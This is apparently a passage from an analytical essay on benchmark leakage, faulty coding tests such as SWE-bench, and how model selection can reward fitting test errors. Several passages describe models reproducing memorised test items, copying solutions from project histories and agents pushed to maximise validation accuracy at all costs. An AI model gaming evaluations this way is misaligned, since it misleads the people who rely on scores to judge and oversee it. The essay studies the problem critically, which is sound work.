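One sign of a leak is an unusually low loss on the test questions, but easy or familiar text also has a low loss. Another is that the model can complete a question from its first half, though the first half may make the rest predictable. Researchers can also compare scores on old questions with scores on fresh ones, as the GSM1k study did, but a lower score on the fresh ones may mean that they are harder.

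*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a stricter test for base models:

1. Show the model a few solved examples and one test question.
2. Let it keep writing after it has answered.
3. Compare what it writes with the other questions in the test set.
4. Count a question as leaked only if the model writes out the whole question, any options or context, and the reference answer.

The match must be exact except for capital letters and spacing. After answering one problem from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order and reproduced the misspelling "examble". A model could hardly do this without having trained on the text.

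The researchers applied the test to four models and 20 benchmarks. Their "Anti-Hack" score marks every leaked question as wrong. All figures are percentages.

| Base model | HumanEval tasks leaked | Average score | Average Anti-Hack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 85.17 | 68.55 |

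ERNIE falls from first place to last. But suppose that, without the leak, it could still have solved 70 per cent of the leaked questions it got right. It would then come first even if its rivals kept their full scores.

The published figures allow a rough check, because they imply how often ERNIE was right on leaked and other questions.

| Benchmark | Questions leaked (%) | Right on leaked questions (%) | Right on other questions (%) |
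|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3 | 100 | 100 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 85.4 | 98.8 | 97.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1 | 92.4 | 86.5 |

If the other questions are a fair guide, leakage added about five points to the GSM8K score and one to the OpenBookQA score, while the Anti-Hack correction removed 74 and 84 points. But the strict test misses questions that the model remembers but doesn't write out exactly, so leakage may have raised the scores on the other questions too. The HumanEval row includes only six of these other questions. The study therefore gives strong evidence that test questions leaked, but much weaker evidence about how much the leak raised the scores.

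Leaks are harder to prove in finished assistants, which don't usually continue the text of a test file. The same study gave Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that can work in a computer terminal, one attempt at each of 63 tasks with hidden tests. On nine tasks, the model stated a rule that was in the hidden tests but not in its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one task.

One music task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers prompted the newer model to list its instructions, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. A model that knows choir music might guess some of these ranges, so this example proves little by itself. The increase in such cases from the older version to the newer one is better evidence, although an automatic judge counted them and the increase doesn't show how the rules got into the newer model.

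### How selection can favour leaked models

Selection can make an accidental leak matter more, even if nobody looks for leaked answers. Suppose one model in ten has trained on a test's answers, which raises its score by five points. Without the leak, the models' scores would follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of two points. Among the models that score at least five points above the average clean model, about nine in ten have trained on the answers. A company that considers only these top models will probably choose one that has trained on the answers.

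A search over training recipes can have the same effect. For example, a team might compare a strict filter for its training data with a loose one. The strict filter yields a model with a true accuracy of 80 per cent. The loose filter lets in more junk, which lowers true accuracy to 79.5 per cent, but it also lets in a tenth of the test questions, which the model then always gets right. It therefore scores

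10 + 0.9 × 79.5 = 81.55

and the team chooses the loose filter. The team has picked a slightly worse model, and believes it to be two points better than it is. If the team keeps the loose filter for its next model, the leak carries over. This is agentless Goodhart if the team doesn't know that the filter affects the leak.

These examples are invented, and the benchleaking study doesn't trace how developers chose their data. A developer could test whether this happens by rerunning its past comparisons without the leaked questions and counting how many winners change.

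### Tests that reject correct solutions

SWE-bench measures whether a model can fix problems in real software. The model receives a description of a problem and the project's code, then writes a change that must pass tests it can't see. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up set of 500 tasks, after engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original ones.

Many faults survived that review, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these tasks:

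- In 35.5 per cent, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentions.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One task described a single fault, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1 per cent had various other faults.

The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, since the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. Most of these faults make scores too low. A model that solved every other task and none of the 82 would score about 84 per cent, and the best published score at the time was 80.9.

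OpenAI also looked for leaks by having another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks. OpenAI gives examples but no overall rate.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Software agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark, while engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. A separate audit in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable.

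Some tests in SWE-bench Pro are so weak that incomplete solutions pass, which makes scores too high. The agents and the researcher identified this as the main fault in 4.1 per cent of the benchmark, and the engineers in 9.4 per cent.

### Fitting a test's errors

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3 per cent, which is more than a model could get from sound tasks alone. The model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7 per cent of the benchmark if 27.4 per cent of the tasks are broken, or at least 14.4 per cent if 34.1 per cent are. Weak tests can't explain all of these passes under either estimate, so the model must also have passed some tasks with other faults. It may have guessed an unstated requirement from the surrounding code or remembered the original solution.

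GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and one of them is a clear example of memory. The task required a setting called "edit_only", which its description doesn't explicitly ask for, but the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting.

A team that selects on such a benchmark may favour models that fit its errors. Suppose 16 per cent of the tasks are faulty, and the team compares two invented models:

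| Model | Sound tasks solved | Faulty tasks passed | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 68.0% |
| B | 78% | 30% | 70.3% |

The team picks B, although A solves more of the sound tasks. This can happen without anyone knowing which tasks are faulty or why B passes them. Testing both models on more tasks with the same faults would only make the team more confident in the wrong choice. B's advantage may still be useful, because a model that guesses which names a project's maintainers would use may also write code that fits the project better.

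This effect of selection is an inference. The audits measured how many tasks were faulty and showed that models remembered some solutions, but they didn't examine how developers chose between versions of a model. Developers could test the inference by separating their old scores on sound tasks from those on faulty ones. If the chosen versions beat the rejected ones mainly on faulty tasks, and the advantage disappeared on repaired tests, selection would have favored versions that benefited from the faults.

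### Between honest selection and gaming

The 17-point gap between identical copies and the inflation from choosing the best of 27 candidates can both arise without anyone intending to game the measure. Singh and colleagues describe the developers' participation as "willful", but the number of private variants doesn't show why a developer tested them.

Other evidence about Llama 4 points more towards gaming than towards luck in the votes. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's organisers said Meta should have made clear that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

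Neither statement explains what Meta did with the 27 variants. The variants' scores and Meta's records of the decision would help. They would point towards honest selection if they showed that Meta released its top-scoring variant to everyone, and towards gaming if they showed that it kept a special variant for the leaderboard.

ERNIE's leak could have been an accident, because public code collections contain copies of HumanEval. But two of the other models reproduced less than a tenth of the same benchmark, which suggests that developers can prevent most such leaks. ERNIE's developer may therefore have been careless, which isn't gaming. The developer's data records could show whether a filter missed reformatted copies or somebody deliberately added or repeated the test files. Training on the answers deliberately would be gaming, as it was for the agents instructed to maximise validation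 accuracy at all costs.

Faulty tests are the closest of these cases to Goodhart's law without gaming, because a team can favour one model over another without knowing that any test is wrong. If developers found the faults and trained their models to fit them, that would be gaming.

A model might also exploit a test without its developer's knowledge. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Honest developers who kept their highest-scoring versions could have selected for this behaviour by accident. Human programmers read project histories too, so copying isn't necessarily gaming. The evidence of gaming would be much stronger if a model had copied solutions after its instructions forbade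 it, or if its developer had known about the copying and still published the score.
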